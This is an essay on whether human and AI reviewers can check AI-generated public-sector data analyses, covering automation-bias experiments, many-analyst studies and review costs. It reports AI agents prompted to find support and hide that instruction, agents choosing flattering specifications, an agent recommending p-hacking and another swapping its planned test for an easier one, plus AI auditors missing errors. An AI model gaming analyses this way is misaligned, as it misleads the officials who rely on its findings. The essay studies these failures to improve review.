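Colorado's labour department has run something close to such a test. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) built a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims. It suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions to send to the worker or the employer. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared drafts without knowing where they came from.

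All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. Drafts the model wrote alone won 54% of comparisons with the questionnaires the department had originally sent, and lost 31%. However, the drafts adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial also beat the originals, perhaps because nobody was hurrying them or because they knew researchers were watching. A department that compared the tool only with its own past work would have wrongly credited the tool with the improvement.

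The trial was small, the department chose the participants, and the model was weak by the standards of late 2026. The trial tested drafting, not error detection. Two adjudicators who said the tool often gave them new topics did write better questions with it, so a bigger trial might find a benefit for some staff. Magesh and colleagues do establish that an agency can run a test like this on real work, and that asking staff whether they like a tool is a poor substitute for such a test.

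### Experiments on people who receive advice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the act names no other psychological bias, although overseers probably have several. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

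Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, their term for following advice when it fits a stereotype. In their first study, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed it about equally whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the source was human or machine. A third study, with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, found neither bias, but it took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the participants careful.

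These studies weaken the idea that officials give machines special deference, but they don't show that officials weigh evidence well. If people are more willing to accept what they already believe, a reviewer who likes street trees may approve the 20% figure with little scrutiny but check a finding of no effect line by line.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found similar results in a larger European experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. An early account by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored the advice, so they weren't blindly obeying the AI. The Lab's later summary (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate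 it.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients with programmes such as food stamps but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

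Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70% on average. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points on questions where unaided caseworkers scored 38%. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers apparently gave up a correct answer they could have reached on their own. Their perception of their chatbot's accuracy was also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. This leaves little reason to trust a reviewer's general impression that a tool is reliable.

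Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on the hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau", so a city can't judge a reviewer by how many findings they send back.

People may correct few of an AI's errors when a city tries to save effort by sending them only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people working alone got 19% of those 76 right. When they had help that showed them the model's leading answers, they got 25% right, a difference that could be chance, and they adopted wrong AI answers more often than not.

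### From a caseworker to an analyst with the code

Most of these experiments involve one case, one recommendation and a known right answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar observation about the usual models of oversight, in all of which a human receives the output of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). The tree study, by contrast, is a chain of choices about data, years and comparisons, each of which an analyst can inspect. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to research and design policy may develop both automation bias and selective adherence, but it says this risk needs more research.

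Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment spent a median of 37 seconds on a question. An assurer might have a day, but might not use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Rebuilding a comparison between neighbourhoods takes much more effort than fixing a label.

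Skill helps reviewers, but less than one might hope. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and lay participants made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 76%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public, and attributes some reduction in the bias to training in decision-making and AI. This is encouraging, although cadets also differ from other people in ways besides training. In the Los Angeles study, years of experience made little difference.

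Access to the working probably matters most. Gosciak and colleagues asked their caseworkers not to look anything up, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion had only memory to check it against. An assurer who doubts the 20% figure can pull the numbers for similar neighbourhoods and find the 17% fall. This also answers much of Green's point that judging a prediction is harder than making one, because an analyst can recompute a difference in complaints, which nobody can easily do for a prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again.

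However, people who have access may still not look. Recruiting News Network reports on an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acting as loan officers could find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another. They often chose not to, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. The parks director has a similar reason not to open the code, but an assurer from another office doesn't, which is a good argument for the AQuA Book's rule on independence.

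The last difference is that an analyst can reject a finding without replacing it. Participants in most experiments had to pick an answer, and a judge has to sentence the defendant. An analyst can write that the data don't settle the question, or keep "complaints fell" and cut "because of the spending". In a real office, this freedom depends on the deadline and on who wants the finding.

The experiments therefore apply almost directly to a director who reads an AI summary and signs it, but much less to an assurer who has the code, the data and a day to review them. Experiments on reviewing data analysis are a better guide to the assurer's work. Both people sign the finding in the same way, so the signature doesn't show which kind of review it received.

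### Better designs for review

Defenders of human review reply that if people review badly, governments should design the review better. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026) recommends that agencies make verification of AI-generated content a standard procedure and have models draw their answers from retrieved documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, but unlike the defenders, he would keep the algorithm out of use until somebody has shown that the improved review works.

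There is decent support for showing reviewers an AI assistant's evidence and search results without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an assistant to help people check whether statements were true, using statements on which the model's confidence was low. The displays that raised accuracy most when the assistant was right also lowered it most when it was wrong. Only showing the evidence and search results alone helped when the assistant was right without hurting when it was wrong. With that display, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the assistant's judgment was right, and was 64% when it was wrong, about the same as the 62% that people managed unaided.

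A data office could easily copy this. The assurer would get the question, the 311 file and the list of queries, but not the 20% figure. Before opening the agent's report, they would write down what comparison the question needs and roughly what answer it gives. An assurer who hasn't seen the number can't be anchored by it, though the benefit might not carry over in full, because fact-checking a statement is simpler than evaluating a programme.

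Making a preliminary judgment before seeing the machine's answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept something. Green cites earlier studies in which such steps helped, but they do not guarantee accurate review. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of them on people judging AI-written plans and drafts. Participants' feedback was still generally less accurate on tasks where the researchers had planted errors.

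Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warning labels work, and that the labels may also put people off correct suggestions. They prefer verbatim quotations from the rules to warnings, because a caseworker can use the quotations to verify an answer, and they are still testing whether these improve accuracy. The equivalent for the tree study would be a link from each number to the query and rows behind it. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for the most consequential questions.

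A city can't tell from this evidence whether its own reviewers would catch a missing comparison group. It could find out in about a month by taking 40 old findings, planting an error in half of them, and giving all 40 to its usual reviewers with the usual deadlines. Half the findings need to be sound because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If the reviewers caught the wrong sums but missed the bad comparisons, the data office could go on reviewing, but its note should read "we checked the arithmetic" instead of "reviewed".

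## Whether a reviewer can tell a sound analysis from a misleading one

A data office can test its reviewers with planted errors because whoever plants an error knows where it is. But a finding can mislead without containing any error. Suppose the parks planner fixes the obvious fault in the tree study by comparing the ten neighbourhoods with similar ones that got no extra money. The planner still has to decide which neighbourhoods count as similar, whether a fallen branch counts as a tree complaint, which years to compare, and how to treat the month of the big storm. With three reasonable options for each of these four choices, there are 81 ways to run the analysis. Some might show that the spending reduced complaints, while others might show no effect or an increase.

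A reviewer who receives one of the 81 analyses can check that the planner carried it out properly, but can't tell from that check what the other 80 would have shown, or whether the planner tried them all and kept the most flattering one.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Good analysts reached different conclusions from the same data long before AI. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported that 29 research teams had used the same football data to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias, meaning a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) notes that the estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players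 to nearly three times the odds (ratios of 0.89 and 2.93).

Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the spread in the teams' answers. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, point out that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs accounted for it. The teams also had little to gain from either answer, unlike a parks director who wants next year's funding.

### Five thousand AI analyses and an AI auditor

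Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and used the football data, a trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers take, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so they couldn't disagree merely because they were answering different questions. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3.

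The researchers also varied the prompt across five "personas". One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth made this the overriding goal and told the agent not to mention the instruction in its report.

A separate AI auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate outputs, and scored it on 13 points of method. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

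The prompt strongly affected the conclusions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was likely or unlikely had a modest effect, and most of the shift came from asking it to find support.

The auditor helped by rejecting runs with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It also rejected 53% and 57% of the runs from the two support-seeking personas, often because the agent had searched through specifications or claimed too much, compared with 21% to 23% for the other three. But removing the failed runs only narrowed the gap between personas, and many runs from the support-seeking personas still passed.

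The auditor also didn't consistently catch a simple mistake. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent misread the direction of its own result, for example by reporting support for a prediction when its estimate had the opposite sign. The researchers corrected these errors with a short program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction. A city could run the same check on every finding before a person reads it.

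Few managers would write a prompt as blatant as the fifth persona's, but they may not need to. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff analyse A/B tests, which are experiments that compare two versions of something. In several sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. For example, it suggested removing readings from unfavourable days. In the tree study, the equivalent would be dropping the month of the storm. The planner could reasonably argue that the storm wasn't the programme's fault, and a reviewer would probably accept this reason without knowing that the planner thought of it only after seeing the result.

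### What reviewers with doctorates made of it

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) contains the most direct test of human reviewers. The paper's AI agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent's prompt stated a belief on one side of the dispute and asked for a rigorous analysis, but did not ask for a particular result. The agent then ran 100 specifications, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one as its finding.

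Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

Because the agents logged every specification, the researchers could see how the gap arose. In the first round the camps got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and the choice of a final specification widened the gap further. In one case, two agents found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while the other treated it as possibly confounded by differences between countries and added adjustments. Both reactions are reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only one of the resulting reports would find little to object to.

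Miao and colleagues then gave 40 of the analyses to reviewers with PhD-level statistical training, three for each analysis. The reviewers didn't know what belief the analyst held or that it was an AI agent. By majority vote, they found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40.

They agreed with one another only weakly, with an AC1 of 0.30. AC1 measures how often reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction is necessary because two reviewers who pass most things will often agree even if neither reads carefully. The formula is

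AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For a pass-or-fail verdict, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. These reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, which puts chance agreement at about 0.43. An AC1 of 0.30 then means that two reviewers gave the same verdict roughly 60% of the time. With three reviewers, that works out at unanimity on only about 16 of the 40 analyses. Miao and colleagues preferred AC1 to the better-known Cohen's kappa because kappa can be misleadingly low when most items pass.

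A planner whose analysis failed review could therefore often get it approved by finding another reviewer. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, wouldn't settle whether the analysis should pass either. It passed 86% of all 160 reports and agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 sampled reports.

The reviewers received a summary of the specification the agent chose, about as detailed as a published paper's, but not the data, the code or the 99 specifications it didn't choose. Their instructions were to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, and not to fail one for making a different choice. The 31 passes therefore don't mean that they overlooked 31 errors. An assurer with the 311 file would catch more outright mistakes, but better reviewers would still find selection just as hard to detect, because the report doesn't contain the evidence of it.

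### When a stated belief makes no difference

Another experiment on the same immigration question seems to contradict this one. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each with a neutral prompt. They then repeated the runs with a prompt telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

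The biased prompt changed the agents' methods. Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex tended to add more controls, although no single change was large enough to rule out chance. The average estimates barely changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could also be due to chance.

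A third prompt asked the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two runs in 20 to 18, while Codex's rose from three to five. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, so the difference was mostly in how it summarised them. A reviewer has a fair chance of catching this if the report includes all the estimates, because a headline saying that the tree programme worked would look odd above twelve estimates that were mostly indistinguishable from zero.

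In a fourth experiment, Allen and Peterson gave 14 models invented data on hospital mergers, so they knew the true effect on prices. They asked the models either to determine the effect or to "show" that prices had or had not risen. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording often shifted their findings most toward the requested answer when asked to show no rise.

| Experiment | Models | What the prompt added | What changed |
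|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | A belief, or an order to find support | Conclusions: modestly with a belief, greatly with an order |
| Allen and Peterson | 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | A wish to show a particular result | Estimates, especially in the more capable models |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | A belief, which the agent had to recall every round | Estimates and conclusions |
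| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | A belief, or an order to select supportive results | Methods with a belief; Claude's verdicts with an order |

The two immigration experiments measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any bias in choosing among them, while Miao and colleagues recorded the one estimate the agent chose. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposed camps, which gives a bigger contrast than comparing one camp with a neutral agent. Their agents could drift over ten rounds and were reminded of their perspective at the start of each. In the first round, before any drift, a stated belief made almost no difference, as in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

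Newer models may also be better at resisting a stated belief. Allen and Peterson's results are a reason to doubt this, since the more capable models resisted less, but they tested older models and asked for a result outright. Nobody seems to have run both immigration designs on the same models, so the effect of the model remains uncertain.

The most likely explanation is that belief alone does little harm, and that the danger comes from searching for support and then choosing what to report. If so, a city needn't worry much that its parks director likes trees, unless the director can keep rerunning the agent until it produces a result that supports that view.

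### Newer replications

AI analysts also disagree when nobody pushes them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026), the newest large test, gave 150 Claude agents (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. A single choice sometimes caused nearly all the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it rising by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%.

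Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report and let the agents revise. Many agents revised their reports, and 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Many agents did converge after seeing five top-rated reports, mainly because they copied them. An agent that has read another's answer therefore gives a poor second opinion.

The results also depend on the vendor. When 35 Codex agents did the same task, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A city that used only Codex would have seen nearly all its agents agree on volume and might have mistaken one product's tendency for a settled answer.

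The test closest to a data office's daily work had a milder result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to use New Brunswick's public appointment records to calculate how often departments reappointed people, and to test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Across 480 attempts, identical instructions produced different estimates, largely because the models sorted records and handled missing values differently. Still, most of the completed runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, and only a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Some questions have a clear enough answer that careless data preparation doesn't change it, but a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether a question is one of them.

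Better models than these are available in late 2026, and they presumably make fewer mistakes. But the disagreement over dollars and shares will remain, because neither side made a mistake.

### One report out of ten

Suppose the tree programme does nothing, but 20% of valid runs support it anyway. If the planner runs the agent once and reports whatever comes out, the chance of a misleading report is 20%. If the planner runs it ten times, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one supports the programme is

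1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89%. Five runs would give 67%, and 20 would give 99%. The planner can attach the supportive run to the budget request and delete the others. The reviewer will find no error in it, because it is a valid run.

The same report is also much weaker evidence when someone has selected it from several runs. If 90% of valid runs would support a programme that works and 20% would support one that doesn't, a single run is 4.5 times as likely to be supportive if the programme works. The most favourable of ten runs is almost certain to be supportive if the programme works and 89% likely to be if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.1. The reviewer would see the same report in both cases, so they would need to know how many runs there were to tell strong evidence from almost none.

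Real runs aren't fully independent, since agents built on the same model share its tendencies. Ten runs with the same prompt would probably produce a misleading result somewhat less often than 89% of the time. But a planner who wanted support could reword the question or switch models, and either would make the runs more varied.

A reviewer who sees all ten runs can't be misled by a selection of the favourable ones. On average, two of the ten runs would support a useless programme, and the chance of six or more doing so is below 1%.

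### What a reviewer should ask for

The plan that the assurer reads before the agent runs should fix the comparison neighbourhoods, the complaint types, the years and how to treat the storm. This leaves less room for disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them deviate from it for good reason, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

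The plan also needs a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. For the tree study, the rule might be that the city will credit the spending only if complaints fell at least five percentage points further than in similar neighbourhoods. A rule is a much better safeguard if the assurer writes and applies it. In the neutral runs by Alizadeh and colleagues, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule, and none of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. When prompted for supportive results, the agent included a rule in eight of its 20 plans. The researchers attribute the jump in support mainly to the 12 plans without one. But 18 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of them had a rule. The agent had written those rules after being told which result was wanted, and in one run it replaced the test in its plan with an easier one.

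The planner could have run the agent before writing the plan, so a date on the plan isn't enough. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that uses language models as instruments, where anyone can run the model, look at the result and revise their method before registering a plan. The remedy in its title is to plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A city can similarly plan for data that don't exist yet. If the planner fixes the method in December and applies it to next year's complaints, nobody can have seen the results before the method was chosen. This takes a year, so it suits a programme that the city expects to continue, but not a request due in March.

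Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. A reviewer could then see whether the planner asked what the trees had achieved or asked for proof that they had worked. The record of every run and prompt should come from the city's server, because the planner may forget runs or deliberately leave them out. Even a server log will have gaps where the data are public, since anyone can download the 311 file and use another tool at home.

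Staff should still be free to explore. The audit in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* separates exploratory analysis, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory analysis, which tests one. A planner could try 50 versions of the tree question to decide what deserves a proper test, as long as nobody presents the best of the 50 results as that test.

Since the log may be incomplete, the assurer should also run the question afresh several times, with neutral wording, to get a distribution of results. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. The assurer can then review the analytic choices in those runs instead of the reports. *ForkSCOPE*, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, reads the code and text of many runs and groups the points where they diverged. It also picks out "silent" decisions, which appear in the code but not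 in the write-up. Its viewer shows reviewers where the runs differ without showing how each option changes the result. An assurer could use it to decide whether a fallen branch counts as a tree complaint before learning which answer helps the parks department.

Once the choices are settled, the assurer can ask how unusual the reported figure is. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an "m-value", which is twice the share of valid specifications with a result at least as high as the reported one, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. If two of 100 valid specifications showed a fall at least as large as the planner's, the m-value would be 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the results that human teams reported had m-values below 0.05, when typical picks would produce about 5%. That suggests selection, but doesn't prove it in any one case. For example,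 the only specification that corrects for the city's change of 311 system might give an unusual result and still be right.

Agreement between runs can mislead as well. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all used the same broad method, and none tried a method that 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. If Boston's built-in instructions led every agent to compare neighbourhoods only with their own past, 100 runs might all show a fall of about 20%, and someone would still have to judge whether the comparison makes sense.

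Gao and Xiao used agents to test the main findings of ten published papers under 1,755 alternative specifications. One finding was positive in all 216 of its specifications, which is stronger support than the original paper provided, although the likely effect was about half the published size. Another paper's conclusion held in 47% of specifications, but 90 of the 91 that supported it also showed an effect before the event that was supposed to cause it. A second company's model repeated all ten assessments and reached the same overall verdict on six. Gao and Xiao recommend treating such results as evidence that the original authors can dispute.

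For the tree study, the assurer's note might then read as follows (with invented figures):

> We ran 60 valid specifications using two companies' models. The estimated effect ranged from a 2% rise in complaints to an 8% fall, and the middle value was a 3% fall. Twelve of the 60 met the agreed rule for crediting the programme. The 20% figure in the draft request has no comparison group and is not among them.

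## What checking costs and how much of it AI can do

An assurer would probably need a week or more to rerun the tree question 60 times, throw out the invalid runs and then talk to the crews. A data office that did this for every finding would soon fall behind. The closest measurements of how long such work takes come from document reviews, not 311 data.

### Hours saved and hours moved

In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, had two junior researchers separately review the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI. The other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two tools that search for academic papers. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, give the hours for each phase:

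| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Choosing which to include | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher who used AI finished 23% sooner. The lead was 36 hours before revisions, but the government officials who had requested the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and fixing it reduced the lead by almost nine hours.

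Only one researcher worked on each side, so the difference could be due to the people and not the tools. Egan and colleagues call the exercise effectively a case study. It also took place nearly three years ago, with the tools of the time. The two researchers recorded only their own hours, so the totals leave out the time senior colleagues spent reading drafts, which a data office would most like to know. The final reviews were similar in quality but had only four studies in common, out of about 20 each, so a reviewer couldn't have used one as the standard for checking the other.

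Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a stopwatch is the wrong instrument for measuring this. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds and then spent two minutes bandaging his throat. An analyst who skips the checks also looks fast, because somebody else will spend the time later, when the error turns up. Lijo therefore compares the time saved with the extra errors that get through:

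break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to correct.

A city can use the same calculation to decide whether to skip a check. Suppose a 20-hour check would stop a misleading finding one time in ten. Skipping it makes sense only if a misleading finding would waste less than 200 hours of work, or the equivalent in money. Sending a graffiti crew to the wrong street would waste much less than that, but doubling the tree budget again because of the 20% figure could easily waste more.

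Review also limits how much time AI can save. On a set of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on work from real occupations, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review somebody else's attempt. If an expert reviews everything, even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109). Faster reviewing would raise that limit. Lijo puts the actual speedup for GPT-5 between 1.1 and 3.6 times, because experts also have to fix or redo the drafts that fail.

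### Sorting consultation responses

Officials have fully checked the work of Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, at least once. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool proposes themes for each question in a public consultation and then assigns every response to one or more of them. The Scottish Government tried it on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Its experts corrected the list of themes before Consult sorted the responses. Because this was the tool's first live consultation, they also reviewed every response by hand, according to Futurescot's *Scottish Government first in UK to use AI tool for analysing consultation*.

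The evaluation compared the two sets of labels with an F1 score, which combines the share of Consult's labels that the officials agreed with and the share of the officials' labels that Consult found:

F1 = 2 × labels in common / (Consult's labels + officials' labels)

The score was 0.76, so if Consult and the officials had each assigned 100 labels, they would have had 76 in common. Digital Government Hub's summary of the results, *Consult Evaluation*, describes this as close to the performance of human reviewers and says the differences barely changed the ranking of themes.

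People also disagree about how to read a response, so a score of 0.76 doesn't mean that Consult got 24% of the labels wrong. The score is probably good enough for telling a minister which concerns came up most often, since a single misplaced response has no effect on the ranking. But that response could be from the one clinic that spotted a legal flaw in the proposal, and the score may not be good enough for finding it. If the officials could see Consult's labels while they worked, automation bias may also have raised the score.

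The time saved looks large. Digital Government Hub gives a median review time of 23 seconds. If that is the time for one answer, a person could check 2,000 responses to all six questions in about 77 hours. A UK government press release on the tool promised that officials would always review the themes and the sorting of responses into them. Checking the themes is a better use of time than checking the sorting, because there are few themes and a bad one spoils every label under it.

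### Two hundred analyses and four reviewers

A hypothetical data office receives 200 analyses a year and has four reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviewing, or 6,000 hours in total. If replicating an analysis takes 60 hours, replicating all of them would take 12,000 hours, twice what the office has.

The AQuA Book recommends checking analyses in proportion to the stakes. The office might replicate the 20 most important analyses in full and spend 20 hours on each of another 60, which is enough to read the code, rerun it and try a few alternative specifications. It might then review the remaining 120 for two hours each.

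| Stakes | Analyses | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Low | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| All | 200 | | 2,640 |

This uses 44% of the available time, so two of the four reviewers could do it.

About three-quarters of the hours saved come from the bottom row, which also carries most of the risk. Somebody has to sort the analyses before anyone has examined them, and a department that wants a quick answer has a reason to call its finding routine. The stakes of an analysis can also change after it is reviewed. A count of tree complaints that the parks department made to schedule its crews may appear a year later in a budget request, having had only a two-hour review. And a small error in an agent's built-in instructions could affect all 120 analyses at once.

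Suppose 12 of the 120 analyses are misleading and a two-hour review catches a quarter of them. The other nine get through without the office knowing. To check for such misses, the office could replicate 20 of the 120, chosen at random, which would take another 1,160 hours. If replication exposes every misleading analysis, the chance of finding at least one of the 12 is about 90%. The office would then know that its two-hour review was missing misleading analyses, but most of them would still be in use.

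With that sample included, the office needs 3,800 hours and still has 2,200 to spare. But AI agents make analyses easy to produce. If the mix of analyses stayed the same, the office would run out of time at about 370 a year, and a city that gave agents to every employee could pass that number quickly. This raises the question of whether AI can do some of the reviewing too.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

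Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as two commercial review tools. The errors covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the results generalised. His first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he made it harder, partly by removing material from the papers. In one paper, he deleted a statistical transformation that the method requires, and in another, the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

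The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different models found different errors. Running the same model three times added nothing. A city that wants a second AI opinion should get it from another model. Cui and Alexander recommend the same for producing analyses.

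All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that every measure was reported, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had tried many measures and kept the best. A careful human reviewer would probably ask about this, but Litvak did not test any human reviewers.

This weakness matters a great deal for the tree study because its worst problems are omissions. The draft has no comparison group, no list of discarded runs and no mention of the power company. A checklist might help, because a question such as "Which neighbourhoods did the analyst compare these ten with?" must be answered even if the report doesn't mention a comparison. The checklist is untested on Litvak's seven, but it would take little effort to try.

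Running the AI is very cheap, and the expense comes from the time people spend judging its comments. None of the general-purpose models cost more than 40 cents per paper, though one commercial tool, Refine.ink, cost about $50. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each, and only a minority can have concerned planted errors. Some of the rest were probably right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not count false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to judge each comment, 51 comments take more than four hours. The 120 low-stakes analyses would then take about 510 hours, and the office had set aside 240. Asking for only the ten most serious comments would bring the work within that limit, but might leave out the one that mattered. In general, the systems that caught more errors also made more comments.

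The benchmark covers one academic field, psychology, and its runs date from March to June 2026, so newer models may do better. Litvak also used an AI judge to match comments to errors and checked only some of its decisions by hand. He cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight fields and found that the best system caught 71.6% of them. The similar results make it less likely that psychology papers are a special case.

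### A reviewer that doesn't look

An AI reviewer has to decide how much to check as well as what to flag. Lijo tested this with briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. The figures came from reports the companies filed after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period.

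The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27 / 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

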